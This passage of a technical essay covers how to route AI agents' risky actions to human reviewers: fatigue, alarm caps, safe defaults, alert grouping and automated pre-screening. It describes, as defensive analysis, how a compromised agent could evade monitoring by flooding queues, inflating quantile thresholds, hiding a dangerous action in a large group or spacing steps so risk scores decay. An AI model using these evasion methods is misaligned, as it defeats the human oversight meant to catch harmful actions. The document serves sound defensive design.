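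A newer method, from *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), bases each deferral partly on whether the person's recent decisions were right, so it doesn't need to assume a particular fatigue curve. This should work better for someone who recovers after lunch or has a bad morning. The experts in the tests were also simulated, but some followed the accuracy of real people who had labelled images. Nine of these people had passed the dataset's attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Both versions of the method consistently beat standard learning to defer.

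A company guarding against rare dangers would struggle to use reviewers' recent accuracy. About 90% of the alarms in the running example are false, so a reviewer who approved everything would still be right about 90% of the time. Each reviewer sees only about six dangerous actions a day, too few to reveal a slump within an afternoon, and the company may not find out promptly which ones they missed. The system might also stop deferring to someone after a few mistakes and then have no way to detect that they have recovered. In Mou and colleagues' tests, the system kept the last observed result until it deferred another case.

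Until someone has tested these methods with real reviewers, limiting how long each person reviews without a break would be safer than relying on a predicted fatigue curve. How the system handles the cases it withholds from a tired reviewer matters even more. In FALCON's tests, the AI decided those cases itself and was often right. But a trigger has usually deferred an action because the system couldn't be trusted to decide alone, so the action should go to a rested colleague or wait.

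### When an attacker fills the queue

Deferring less during a backlog makes sense if the length of the queue is unrelated to how dangerous the next action is. Saketos and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that each case is independent of earlier ones. An attacker can break this assumption by filling the queue with harmless cases and then taking a dangerous action.

With the values used above, an action with a 10% chance of being harmful would go to a reviewer if the queue were empty, but would run without review once seven cases were waiting. With a fixed threshold, a flood of cases would delay and tire the reviewers, and Turan's simulation suggests that this alone can get a malicious action approved. But the action would still join the queue, where a safe default could hold it. If the trigger responds to the backlog, the alarm is suppressed and no reviewer sees the action.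 An attacker who can try the same action repeatedly may not need a flood, because one of the attempts is likely to come at a busy time.

Lykouris and Weng's separate counts offer only partial protection. A flood of text posts wouldn't directly make the system less likely to defer videos, but it would draw reviewers away from them. An attacker could also flood the queue with harmless actions of the same type as the harmful one. In FALCON, a flood of harmless cases would raise a reviewer's workload until the system sent that reviewer only the hardest cases.

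Reviewers may add to the problem by becoming more selective. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, people who want to keep total costs down respond to congestion by checking only the riskier output and spending less time on each check. If the trigger has already removed the moderate risks from the queue, reviewers who skim on busy days could approve some of the serious ones that remain. Errors they miss may also return as repair work for the same team, which lengthens the queue again.

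One safeguard is a severity level above which the trigger ignores the backlog. Weighting errors by severity already provides some of this protection. If an error has a weight of 10,000 instead of 100, the system defers once the chance of error reaches 0.2% with 17 cases waiting, or 1% with 97. But this still depends on the system's estimate of the chance of harm, which an attacker will try to keep low. For the most severe actions, it is safer to use a fixed threshold and hold the action until a reviewer decides, however long the queue.

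The exempt group has to be small enough for people to review even on a bad day. Exempting all 500 of the example company's daily actions on live customer systems would create more than four days of review work every day. Exempting only those with a risk score above 1.5 would leave about 35 a day, including an average of 1.7 of the two most harmful actions. Reviewers could take these first and still have about 85 reviews for everything else. Even if the number of exempt cases tripled, they would fit within the attention budget, though little time would remain for other reviews.

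An attacker who knew the rule could aim the flood at the exempt group instead. Membership in that group should therefore depend on what an action can do, such as permanently deleting customer records, and not on wording or other features that an agent can easily imitate. Since the system holds these actions by default, a flood of them would stop legitimate work but would not let the harmful action run without review. The attack would still be damaging, and reviewers could approve the harmful action if they hurried to clear the queue.

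## Setting alarm caps and deciding what happens when they are reached

Accidental or deliberate floods of alarms can exceed what any team can review, so a designer needs to limit how many reach people. With a target rate, the designer adjusts the alarm threshold so that the average number of alarms over time matches the attention budget, but far more can still arrive on a bad day. A hard cap stops delivering alarms once they reach a set number, whatever their scores. The system then has to hold, refuse or allow the cases beyond the cap, and that choice often matters more than the size of the cap.

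### Setting the threshold from recent scores

The simplest way to hit a target alarm rate is to set the threshold at a quantile, the score below which a given share of past cases fall. To get about 120 alarms from 10,000 actions, the example company could sort the last 10,000 risk scores each night and use the 120th highest as the next day's threshold. This works for any score distribution, and the threshold adjusts automatically if an update to the detector raises every score.

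The number of alarms would still vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 15, because chance affects both the threshold and the next day's actions. Setting the threshold from ten days of scores would reduce the standard deviation to between 11 and 12, close to the minimum for alarms that arrive at random.

ThriftyDAgger, the robot that asks for help in novel or risky situations, was an early use of this method. In a simulated task, threading a ring over a cylinder, Hoque and colleagues set a target of requesting help at 1% of time steps and applied it to each test separately. Novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of time steps and risk at 0.79%. The researchers describe both rates as approximately within the budget. But the risk test applied only to situations that were not already novel, so together the tests triggered requests at 1.94% of time steps, almost twice the target.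 A designer who combines several tests should set their thresholds based on the total number of alarms.

The robot had a stricter rule for taking back control than for giving it up. Its risk score had to fall below the median for past situations, and its proposed action had to be close to the supervisor's. With a single threshold, control could have switched back and forth whenever the risk hovered near it. The gap between the two rules prevented this.

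After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. The success rate was 57 of 100 for a robot whose supervisor had watched it constantly during training and chosen when to step in. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's score to 49. In a separate test, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times on average and its robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10 interruptions and 5.1 tasks for the best earlier method in which the robot decides when to ask.

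These results from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a supervisor could choose a workload and let the system find the thresholds, but the study was small and nobody was trying to manipulate the robot. Hoque and colleagues also suggested a lower target workload at night, when fewer operators are available. If the trigger guards against dangerous actions, a lower target would suppress more true alarms at night, so holding some cases until morning may be safer.

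### How an attacker can raise the threshold

Anyone who can influence recent scores has some control over a threshold based on them. Suppose an attacker has taken over one of the company's agents and wants it to take an action that will score 2.9. At the usual threshold of 2.3, the action would go to a reviewer. But if the agent first takes about 100 harmless actions that score above 3, they will fill most of the top 120 places and push the next day's threshold to about 3. The attacker's action then runs without review. Reviewers also stop seeing nearly half of the other dangerous actions that would have reached them.

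On the first day, the 100 harmless actions raise extra alarms, which might make someone suspicious. If the attacker keeps producing them, alarms return to about 120 a day once the threshold adjusts, so a manager who watches only the total will see nothing wrong. Setting the threshold from a longer period of scores mainly slows the attack. With ten days of scores, the attacker would need about 1,000 harmless actions, but could still produce them at 100 a day. A busy new project with high-scoring but harmless actions could have the same effect by accident.

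One defence is to count only a few of the highest scores from any one agent when calculating the threshold. Another is to require a person's approval before the threshold can rise above a ceiling, perhaps 2.5. The system can safely lower the threshold automatically, since setting it too low takes up reviewing time but doesn't hide anything. With a ceiling, a burst of high-scoring actions produces more alarms than the budget allows, and the hard cap then applies.

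### What a hard cap costs

Suppose the threshold stays at 2.3 and alarms arrive at random, averaging 119 over an eight-hour working day. The company could cap alarms at either 120 a day or 15 an hour, which allows the same daily total. But the hourly cap would turn away about 10% of the alarms and the daily cap only about 3%, because under a daily cap the company can use reviews left over from quiet hours during busy ones.

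If alarms are independent, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is about equal to the cap, *c*, the share turned away is roughly

1 ÷ √(2π*c*)

This gives 10.3% for the hourly cap of 15 and 3.6% for the daily cap of 120. The exact figures are slightly lower because 119 alarms is just under the cap of 120. If nobody reviews the overflow, the hourly cap leaves about 1.1 dangerous actions a day unreviewed, and the daily cap leaves about 0.4.

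Those losses are larger than necessary, because a cap rejects whatever arrives last, including cases with very high scores. On average, 9.8% of the alarms it rejects are true. Raising the threshold slightly would instead remove the lowest-scoring alarms, of which only about 2.7% are true. The company should therefore control its normal workload with the threshold and keep the cap for emergencies.

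A token bucket is a more flexible kind of cap. The system adds tokens to a bucket at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and each alarm delivered to a reviewer uses one. An alarm that arrives when the bucket is empty becomes overflow. The refill rate limits the long-run average, and the size of the bucket limits how large a burst can be. If the company adds 15 tokens an hour during working hours and the bucket holds 15, reviewers can get at most 30 alarms in any 60 minutes.

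The table below compares the three limits on an ordinary day and on a day when an expired password causes 300 extra alarms within ten minutes at the start of the afternoon. The last column excludes those 300 alarms.

| Limit | Share turned away on an ordinary day | Most alarms in any 60 minutes | Other alarms turned away on the afternoon of the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 a day | 3% | 120 | 59 |
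| 15 in each clock hour | 10% | 30 | 19 |
| Token bucket (15 an hour, holds 15) | 3% | 30 | 8 |

The surge uses up the rest of the daily cap within minutes, so reviewers see almost nothing else until the next day. About six of the 59 other alarms would be for dangerous actions. The hourly cap loses more alarms on ordinary days but recovers at the next hour. The token bucket does at least as well as either on every measure here, because it saves some unused capacity and starts refilling immediately.

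These losses also result from planning to use 99% of the budget. A threshold of 2.4 leaves enough spare time that either the daily cap or the token bucket would reject less than one alarm a month in ordinary conditions. Reaching the limit would then be good evidence that something had changed, and the system should immediately alert someone who can find out what.

### Limits for each source, cool-downs and reserved reviews

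A single limit for the whole company lets one faulty agent use up all the reviews. A separate token bucket for each agent prevents this, as long as an agent can't get more reviews by starting copies of itself. The company could also pause any agent that empties its bucket while the others keep working. Anthropic's coding agent similarly stops after repeated blocks.

The company also needs limits by cause, such as the system that the agents are trying to reach or the rule that triggered the alarm. Limits for each agent would not help with the expired password, because each of the 300 agents would raise only one alarm. But if 300 agents request access to the same database and one of them intends to steal from it, a limit for that database may hide that agent's request among the overflow.

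With a cool-down period, the system sends one alarm about a particular agent and type of action, then no more of that kind for, say, 30 minutes. This stops an agent that retries a blocked command every few seconds from filling the queue. The system should still block the repeated attempts during the cool-down. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately trigger an alarm with a harmless action and then have half an hour to do something similar but harmful.

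Reserved reviews prevent routine alarms in the morning from using up the cap before a severe one arrives in the afternoon. The example company has about 35 actions a day that affect live customer systems and score above 1.5. Reserving 45 reviews for them would be enough on about 96% of days. To make room, the company would have to raise the threshold for everything else to about 2.5. Reviewers could use any reserved reviews left near the end of the day on other held cases.

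### Choosing a safe default for the overflow

Before relying on a default, the company can try to get the overflow reviewed. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* recommends adding another person when one can't handle the volume. The engineer on call can also pass alerts to a backup or downgrade urgent ones to tickets, which people answer in hours or days. If the team can fix the cause in a reasonable time, it can silence the alerts until the date it expects the fix to be ready. That date gives the team a deadline, and the alerts should resume then, because alerts silenced "for now" can easily stay off.

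When there is nobody left to ask, the system must do one of four things with the action.

| Default | If the action is dangerous | If the action is harmless | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No harm until someone decides | Work stalls | Fill the queue so that work stops or reviewers rush |
| Refuse | No harm from this attempt | The agent fails or tries another way | Get legitimate work refused, or keep retrying |
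| Do something reversible | Limited harm, if someone reverses it in time | Most work continues | Act faster than anyone can reverse it |
| Proceed | Full harm | No delay | Fill the queue, then act |

Proceeding is usually the worst choice for cases that were serious enough to raise an alarm. If there are about nine false alarms for each true one and a dangerous action costs $10,000, refusing is better than proceeding as long as each needless refusal costs less than about $1,100. For an alarm that only just reached the threshold, the limit is about $280. Refusing a password reset costs far less than $280, but refusing to restart a failed payment system might cost far more. Designers should therefore set a default for each type of action.

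Waiting keeps a person in charge of the decision, but how much disruption it causes depends on where the system stops. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's cars waited at junctions. Waymo says more than 96% of the long stops that day ended with the car continuing on its own. People had to retrieve the other cars by hand, in at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count.

Waymo later told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves so they wouldn't add to the congestion. If the cars had parked automatically after a few minutes without an answer, they might have blocked fewer junctions. But parking would not always be possible, since a car that can't determine whether it is safe to cross may also be unable to reach the kerb.

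For a software agent, a reversible action might be moving files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them, or saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The company has to keep the action reversible for longer than the backlog lasts. If reviewers are a day behind, a one-hour window for restoring files is of little use. Some actions, such as sending confidential data to an outside address, have no reversible version, so the agent has to either wait or refuse.

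An attacker may want the system to stop. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword (2024)* describes attacks that make a language model's safety filter treat a user's legitimate requests as dangerous and block them. The attacker can do this by planting adversarial text in the user's prompts or by corrupting the data used to fine-tune the filter. Similarly, an attacker who triggered enough alarms to keep the example company at its caps could halt its agents without getting a harmful action approved. That would be especially serious if some of those agents were defending the network.

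The company can contain the stoppage by giving each source its own limit and identifying in advance the few tasks that must continue. It can pre-approve a narrow version of those tasks, such as restarting a particular server from a known copy, so that they don't need a review during a flood. This is better than changing the default to "proceed", because the attacker could then use the same flood to get harmful actions through.

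### Repeated login prompts

Login approvals show how an attacker can defeat a safe default by trying repeatedly. Many companies require a second check after a password, commonly a prompt on the user's phone to approve or deny the login. If the user does nothing, the login fails. But someone who has stolen the password can keep triggering prompts until the user approves one by mistake or to make them stop. This is called an MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue attack, or prompt bombing.

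Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attack of this kind on one of its contractors. The attacker, who had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web, repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained greater access to internal tools, including Slack. The attacker appeared to have downloaded some internal messages and invoice information. Uber doesn't say how many requests the contractor received or why they accepted one, so the case is better evidence of the danger of unlimited retries than of fatigue.

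About 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, written when Weinert was Microsoft's director of identity security. If every prompt had the same independent chance, *p*, the chance that a user would approve at least one of *n* prompts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, that is about 5% after five prompts and 39% after 50. In practice, *p* could rise as the user gets annoyed or fall as they get suspicious, but either way a limit on prompts gives the attacker fewer attempts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's login guidelines since July 2025, recommends a "reasonable limit" on prompts since the last successful login but doesn't give a number.

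A limit may help less than the Uber case suggests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analysed 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 and found that users accepted 5% of them. Most users who accepted had received between one and five prompts, and very few had received 20 to 50. A cap of five would therefore have prevented only a minority of the successful attacks. The published figures don't show how many prompts users who didn't accept had received, so we can't tell whether each extra prompt made approval more or less likely.

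Attackers also seemed to send each user a few prompts and then move on. In the United States, attempts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in anyway. At a 1% acceptance rate, an attacker with 100 stolen passwords who sent one prompt to each user would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one account. A limit on prompts per user would not stop this, so the company also needs to watch for failed logins across all its accounts.

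After reaching a limit, the system can do more than stop sending prompts. Repeated prompts that the user didn't request mean that someone else has the password. Weinert recommends automatically changing the passwords of such users, which ends the attack because the old password no longer works. The equivalent for an agent that repeatedly reaches its alarm limit would be to suspend its access until someone has investigated.

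### Making approval harder to give by accident

Some login systems try to make users more careful by showing a code on both the login screen and the phone and asking them to approve only if the two match. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) tested this with 65 people, who each completed 24 logins. They approved at least 95% of the genuine logins and about half of the fraudulent ones. Neither the length of the code (four or six characters) nor the number of devices (one or two) made a significant difference. NIST no longer accepts this method, because users can approve without comparing the codes.

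Number matching instead makes the user type a number from the login screen into the phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the login out of habit. Microsoft tested number matching with some customers, along with prompts that showed the app and the location of the login. Weinert reports that the combination "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks", but doesn't give the number of users or attacks, or separate the effects of the two changes. An attacker can still phone the user and persuade them to enter the number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends number matching in *Implementing Number Matching* as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt login methods that resist phishing.

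The same idea would work less well for approving an agent's actions, because the prompt for a dangerous action contains everything needed to approve it, whereas the prompt for a fraudulent login lacks the number. A reviewer who has to type the name of the folder an agent would delete will at least have read the name. Typing might therefore reduce accidental approvals without helping a reviewer who misjudges what the action would do.

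Microsoft (2023) also sends fewer notifications without discarding any login requests. When a login looks risky, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar place, the user's phone shows no notification. Instead, the login screen tells the user to open the app, where the request is waiting. Microsoft says this prevented more than 6 million notifications within a few months, the vast majority of them caused by attackers. It doesn't report how many genuine users failed to find their requests.

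This works because a genuine user is trying to log in and so has a reason to look for the request. The example company could handle some of its overflow the same way, by holding the action without alerting anyone and listing it where the agent's owner can find it. An owner who is waiting for the work will probably look, while an attacker's filler actions may sit there unnoticed. The list would be less useful for agents that run unattended, because their work could stop without anyone noticing.

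## Grouping related alerts into one review

When an expired password makes 300 agents request unusual access, a cap counts their requests as 300 separate alerts. A system that detected the common cause could present them as one group, which a reviewer might settle in fifteen minutes. But if one of those agents was using the confusion to steal data, the reviewer might never open its request.

### One fault, hundreds of alarms

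Industrial plants had this problem before AI agents did. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to HSE. Many of the alarms were presumably knock-on effects of the same lightning strike, but the operators had to deal with them one at a time. Grouping them under "lightning" would have shortened the list, but it could also have hidden the most important fact, that a vessel was filling with liquid, because that was part of the same upset. A useful summary would have put the vessel at the top. The IChemE Safety Centre names a related mistake, showing the cause of a problem and its effects with similar priority.

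*SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incident in Alibaba Cloud's network. Half the cables linking one of its data centres to the internet failed at once, setting off more than 10,000 alerts within minutes. Different monitoring tools reported broken links, lost data, falling traffic and unreachable devices. Operators isolated the devices that seemed faulty, but this didn't help because congestion was causing the data loss. One tool had reported congestion at the start, but the other alerts buried its message, and recovery took several hours.

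### From alarms to groups

The simplest step is to remove exact duplicates, such as repeated alarms about one agent retrying the same blocked command. In an industrial plant, an alarm may "chatter", switching on and off rapidly as a reading hovers around its limit. Most chattering can be prevented by a short delay or a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading is clearly back to normal. The system should still count the repeats, because 400 attempts mean something different from one. It also has to distinguish repeated alarms from repeated actions. Ten identical requests to send a payment could be ten separate payments, so approving one shouldn't approve the rest.

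The next step is to merge alerts that are close in time and origin. Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, link each alert to the most recent one that shares an internet address, machine or user with it. They then cut any link that spans too long a time, and the alerts that remain connected form a group. Two alerts with nothing in common can end up in the same group if a third shares something with each, which can help an analyst follow an attack from one machine to another. But the designer has to exclude values that appear in so many alerts that they connect unrelated ones, such as the address of a proxy server that handles everyone's traffic.

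Alarms with a shared cause can come from different places at different times, so grouping them may take a further step. *S-DAPT-2026* (2026), which presents a synthetic dataset of long-running network attacks, removes redundant alerts, clusters the rest within a time window and then looks for links between clusters. Julisch argued in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* (2001) that people should use clusters to find the root causes of alarms and resolve them. Finding the best clusters is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of alarms, and Julisch used an approximation.

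The way to resolve a cause depends on the cause. The patent application *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms* lists fixing a configuration, repairing a compromised component, blocking an attacker at the firewall and filtering alarms that are probably benign. In *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering*, Al-Mamory and Zhang found that most root causes of false alarms were not attacks, which suggests that much of the work is ordinary maintenance.

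Finally, the reviewer needs one summary of the group that gives the likely cause, the number of alerts, the period they cover and each kind of action involved. It should list the most severe alert first and link to every original. Yang and colleagues found that their operators could diagnose a failure quickly from up to about 20 alerts, and cared more about which types were present than how many of each. SkyNet is therefore designed to replace thousands of alerts with about ten messages.

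### A similarity score worked by hand

To decide whether a new alarm belongs to an existing group, a system can score how well they match. Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, published an influential version in 2001:

similarity = sum of (weight × match) ÷ sum of weights

Each match is between 0 and 1, and the sums include only features that both the alarm and the group have. A feature's weight is how strongly the designer expects related alarms to match on it. For example, if an expired password affects many agents, the agent's identity should have a low weight.

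Suppose the company's first alarm comes from an agent that asks to read a customer database after a failed login. The table compares that request with three later ones, using invented weights. The time match falls to 0.5 after an hour, as in Valdes and Skinner's system.

| Feature | Weight | Read request after 4 minutes | Export request after 6 minutes | Read request after 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
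| Database | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reason the login failed | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Agent | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Similarity | | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The weights add up to 3, so the score for the first comparison is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.97. If the system merged anything above 0.75, all three requests would join the group, including the attempt to export the data. Valdes and Skinner prevent this by setting a minimum match for important features. If the type of action had to match by at least 0.8, the export request would start its own group however well it matched on everything else. A 30-minute time window would also separate the last request, which might otherwise join a group that someone had already approved.

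Over three weeks on a live network, Valdes and Skinner's system grouped 4,439 alerts into 604, a reduction of 86%, although they report only one-half to two-thirds in their summary. In a simulated 15-minute attack, it reduced more than 1,000 alerts to about 60. It also grouped ten small probes that came from two addresses over nearly six days, each of which might have looked trivial alone. Valdes and Skinner didn't measure how often grouping hid a real attack. Their results are now mainly of historical interest.

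### Volume saved and true alarms lost

A reduction in alert volume means little without a count of the true alarms that reviewers no longer see, because merging every alarm into one group would reduce the volume by almost 100%. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on alerts from four services at a large internet company. Keeping only the central alert in each cluster reduced the volume by 89% to 91%, and suppressing alerts that resembled one from the previous minute reduced it by 87% to 88%. But both methods had low recall, which is the share of important alerts that a filter keeps, and discarded some alerts that engineers had linked to real incidents. Keeping only the central alert is a poor way to find danger because the dangerous alert in a cluster is often unlike the others.

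AlertGuardian removed 94% to 95.5% of alerts and had higher recall than either method. It adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, then filters out real alerts that tend to occur alongside it, on the theory that constant alerts are noise. This makes sense for equipment faults, but an attacker could try to set off an alert so steadily that the system filters it out. AlertGuardian also replaces identifiers, such as the name of the affected component, with generic labels. Without this step, the share of alerts removed fell by five or six percentage points. But for an agent's actions, the name of the database may be all that distinguishes a harmless request from a dangerous one.

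AlertGuardian then uses a language model to summarise the remaining alerts. On one service, the summaries identified the root cause 90.5% of the time, or 82.5% if the model couldn't look up the company's documents and past incidents. Engineers receive no summary if the model judges that they don't need to act. It was right about whether action was needed 98.5% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate unnecessary summaries from missed problems, which are much worse.

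Language models can also help group alerts. The review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025) describes COLA, a system that combines statistical links between alerts with a language model's reasoning, guided by the operators' standard procedures. Yang and colleagues decided against language models for SkyNet, partly because just one of their data sources produced about 10 million entries every 15 minutes. The example company has only 119 alarms a day, so volume would not be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues also worried that a wrong diagnosis would waste operators' time, and in a deference trigger a wrong grouping could hide an attack.

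Alibaba Cloud reports that SkyNet missed no failures in its first 18 months, and that the average time to contain a severe failure fell by 80%. A similar record for a trigger would be much weaker evidence that it had caught every dangerous action, because customers soon notice when a network fails, but a stolen file may go unnoticed for months.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, use related alerts to rank each alert instead of merging them. An alert's score depends mainly on how many different types of alert the same machine or address produced within an hour, and partly on the number of alerts within a minute and their severity. In one dataset, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, a team that reviewed only the top 10% would have seen 43 of the true ones, compared with about 29 if it had ranked them by severity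 alone. In another, with 51 true alerts and 1,768 false ones, the top 10% contained 50 of the true ones, compared with about eight when ranked by severity alone.

Uetz and colleagues chose the weights for each test using the other datasets, so they didn't tune the method on the data they tested it on. But seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The best version also had to wait half an hour, because it counted alerts that came after the one it was scoring. When it used only earlier alerts, the chance that a random true alert outranked a random false one fell from an average of 92% to 75%. A trigger that already holds actions until someone reviews them could wait for some of the later alerts, which would let it use the better ranking.

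### A dangerous request in a harmless group

Suppose a group has *n* members, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer opens *k* of them at random. Every member is equally likely to be among those opened, so

chance of seeing the dangerous member = *k* ÷ *n*

If a reviewer checks 5 of 1,001 grouped actions at random, the chance that the one dangerous action is among them is about 0.5%. With a 90% catch rate, the reviewer would stop it about 0.45% of the time, compared with 90% if it had arrived alone.

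Finding five harmless requests in a group is very weak evidence that the rest are harmless. Even if 45% of a large group were dangerous, a reviewer who opened five at random would find nothing wrong about 5% of the time. Random checks show what most of a group is like, but they are of little use for finding a single exception.

The reviewer's decision about the group matters as much as how many members they open. Approving all 300 requests would let the dangerous one through, but refusing them all would stop it even if nobody had seen it. In the expired password example, the reviewer could renew the password and cancel every request. The harmless agents would then regain their normal access and have no reason to ask for anything unusual, so an agent that asked again would stand out. Fixing the root cause, as Julisch recommended, would therefore improve security as well as save time.

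Reviewers should be able to refuse or cancel a whole group of actions at once, but approve only those they have seen. If they must approve many actions at once, they could grant them all the same narrow permission, such as ten minutes of read-only access to one table. A malicious agent could still read that table, but it couldn't export the whole database or delete anything.

### Making the exception visible

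When work has to continue, the system needs to draw the reviewer's attention to the dangerous member of a group. Valdes and Skinner gave each group the highest priority any of its members had reached. Ranking groups by their average would be almost useless, because adding an action with a risk score of 4 to 1,000 actions that score 2.3 raises the average only to 2.302.

Even the highest score in a group helps only if it belongs to the dangerous action. In the running example, a dangerous action grouped with 300 harmless ones whose scores are typical of false alarms would outrank all of them only about 11% of the time. In a group that large, a few harmless actions are likely to have very high scores. It is safer to rank actions first by what they could do, such as delete customer records, and then use risk scores to order those with similar consequences.

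Opening one alert of each kind uses a reviewer's time much better than opening alerts at random. If a group contains 1,000 requests to read data and one to export it, the reviewer can see both kinds by opening two, whereas two random checks would find the export request only 0.2% of the time. For the same reason, a new kind of action should reopen a group after the reviewer has decided on it. Uetz and colleagues' results offer some support, because variety was the best single guide to true alerts, while the rarity of an alert's type did no better than chance. A mixture of alerts on one machine therefore seems more informative than one unusual alert.

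A cool-down period should also end early if something new or more severe happens. This matters most when the period is long. For example, one design in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) adds up the evidence about each user or machine, raises an alert, and then sends no more alerts about that user or machine for six hours.

Limiting the size of a group reduces the harm a mistaken approval can do, but it does little to help the reviewer find a hidden dangerous request. With a maximum of 50, the 300 requests would form six groups, and mistakenly approving one group would let through at most 50 actions instead of 300. If the reviewer opened five requests at random from each group, the chance of seeing the dangerous one would be 10%, the same as if they opened 30 from a single group of 300.

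Groups also need a maximum lifetime. If an alarm joins a group whenever it arrives within 30 minutes of the last one, an agent that acts every 29 minutes could keep the group open indefinitely. Filters that remove alarms with a known cause need a time limit too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that narrowing a detection rule is permanent, unlike deciding what to do with one alert. It cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were true attacks, which helps explain why people narrow the rules. Many plants instead let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it can sound again. The company could let its filters expire in the same way and renew them only if someone confirmed that the cause was still present and harmless.

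An attacker who can control the features used to group alerts can choose which group to hide in. Valdes and Skinner gave the source address a low weight in attacks where the attacker was likely to have faked it. For AI agents, the risky features include the agent's stated reason for an action and any file names or text it writes. Records made outside the agent, such as the login it used and the system it tried to reach, are harder for it to fake. A language model that groups alerts by reading the agent's explanation would be especially easy to mislead.

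An attacker can also control how often an alarm occurs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reduces the weight of signals from rules that fire often. Under its default formula, with natural logarithms, a signal scored 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 if its rule hasn't been firing, but only 0.16 if the rule fires 100 times a day. An attacker could therefore trigger the rule repeatedly with harmless actions before doing something harmful. And if the attacker controls one of the 300 agents with the expired password, that agent's request may match the others on every trustworthy feature. In that case, cancelling the group is safer than trying to find the exception.

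### Merging too little

Keeping every alert separate is also risky, because it uses up reviews and can make an attack look like a series of minor events. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each might be too minor to review alone, but together on one machine within a day they could mean that malware is stealing data.

The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* combines such signals with the formula

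new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new signal)

The system raises an alert only when the risk reaches 0.7. Two different signals with weights of 0.5 raise the risk to 0.75 if they arrive together, but neither would trigger an alert if the system recorded them under different users. The risk also halves every six hours, so if the second signal came six hours after the first, the total would reach only about 0.63. An attacker who knew this could avoid an alert by waiting between steps. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, but note that a single attack step often sets off several rules at once, which makes it harder to hide.

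A designer can use different time windows for making decisions and detecting patterns. The company could let reviewers settle requests in 30-minute groups while keeping several weeks of history for each agent and system. The longer history could trigger a new alarm about a slow attack, but an old approval would never apply to a new action.

To measure both kinds of grouping error, the company can have someone sort a sample of past alarms by incident and compare every pair with the system's groups. Suppose six alarms came from incident A and four from incident B. The system puts five from A and one from B in one group, puts the other three from B in a second, and leaves the last from A alone. Of the 18 pairs it grouped together, 5 mix the two incidents, so 28% of its pairings are wrong. Of the 21 pairs that belong together, it missed 8, or 38%. Raising the similarity threshold would usually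 reduce the first percentage and increase the second.

These percentages can still hide the most serious error. If the system groups one dangerous action with 1,000 harmless ones from the same incident, only 0.2% of the pairs in that group are wrong. The company should also add known dangerous actions to realistic groups of past alarms and count how many of those actions the reviewer would see before deciding.

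## Screening alarms automatically before a person sees them

Grouping alarms reduces the number of decisions, but a person still has to deal with every group. A pre-screener can clear alarms before anyone sees them. It is often a slower, more expensive model that checks only the cases the trigger has flagged. With a pre-screener, the example company could handle the alarms from a much more sensitive trigger, but it would miss any dangerous action that the pre-screener cleared by mistake.

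### How the stages combine

Each stage passes on some share of the false alarms it receives and some share of the true ones. The shares multiply:

false alarms that reach a person = harmless actions × share the trigger flags × share the pre-screener passes on

The same formula gives the true alarms, with dangerous actions in place of harmless ones. Suppose the company lowers its threshold from 2.3 to 1.5 and adds a pre-screener that passes on 10% of false alarms and 85% of true ones. Then

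false alarms = 9,980 × 0.067 × 0.10 ≈ 67

true alarms = 20 × 0.841 × 0.85 ≈ 14.3

| | Harmless actions | Dangerous actions | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 9,980 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 1.5 | 667 | 16.8 | 2.5% |
| Passed on by the pre-screener | 67 | 14.3 | 17.7% |
| Flagged at 2.3, with no pre-screener | 107 | 11.6 | 9.8% |

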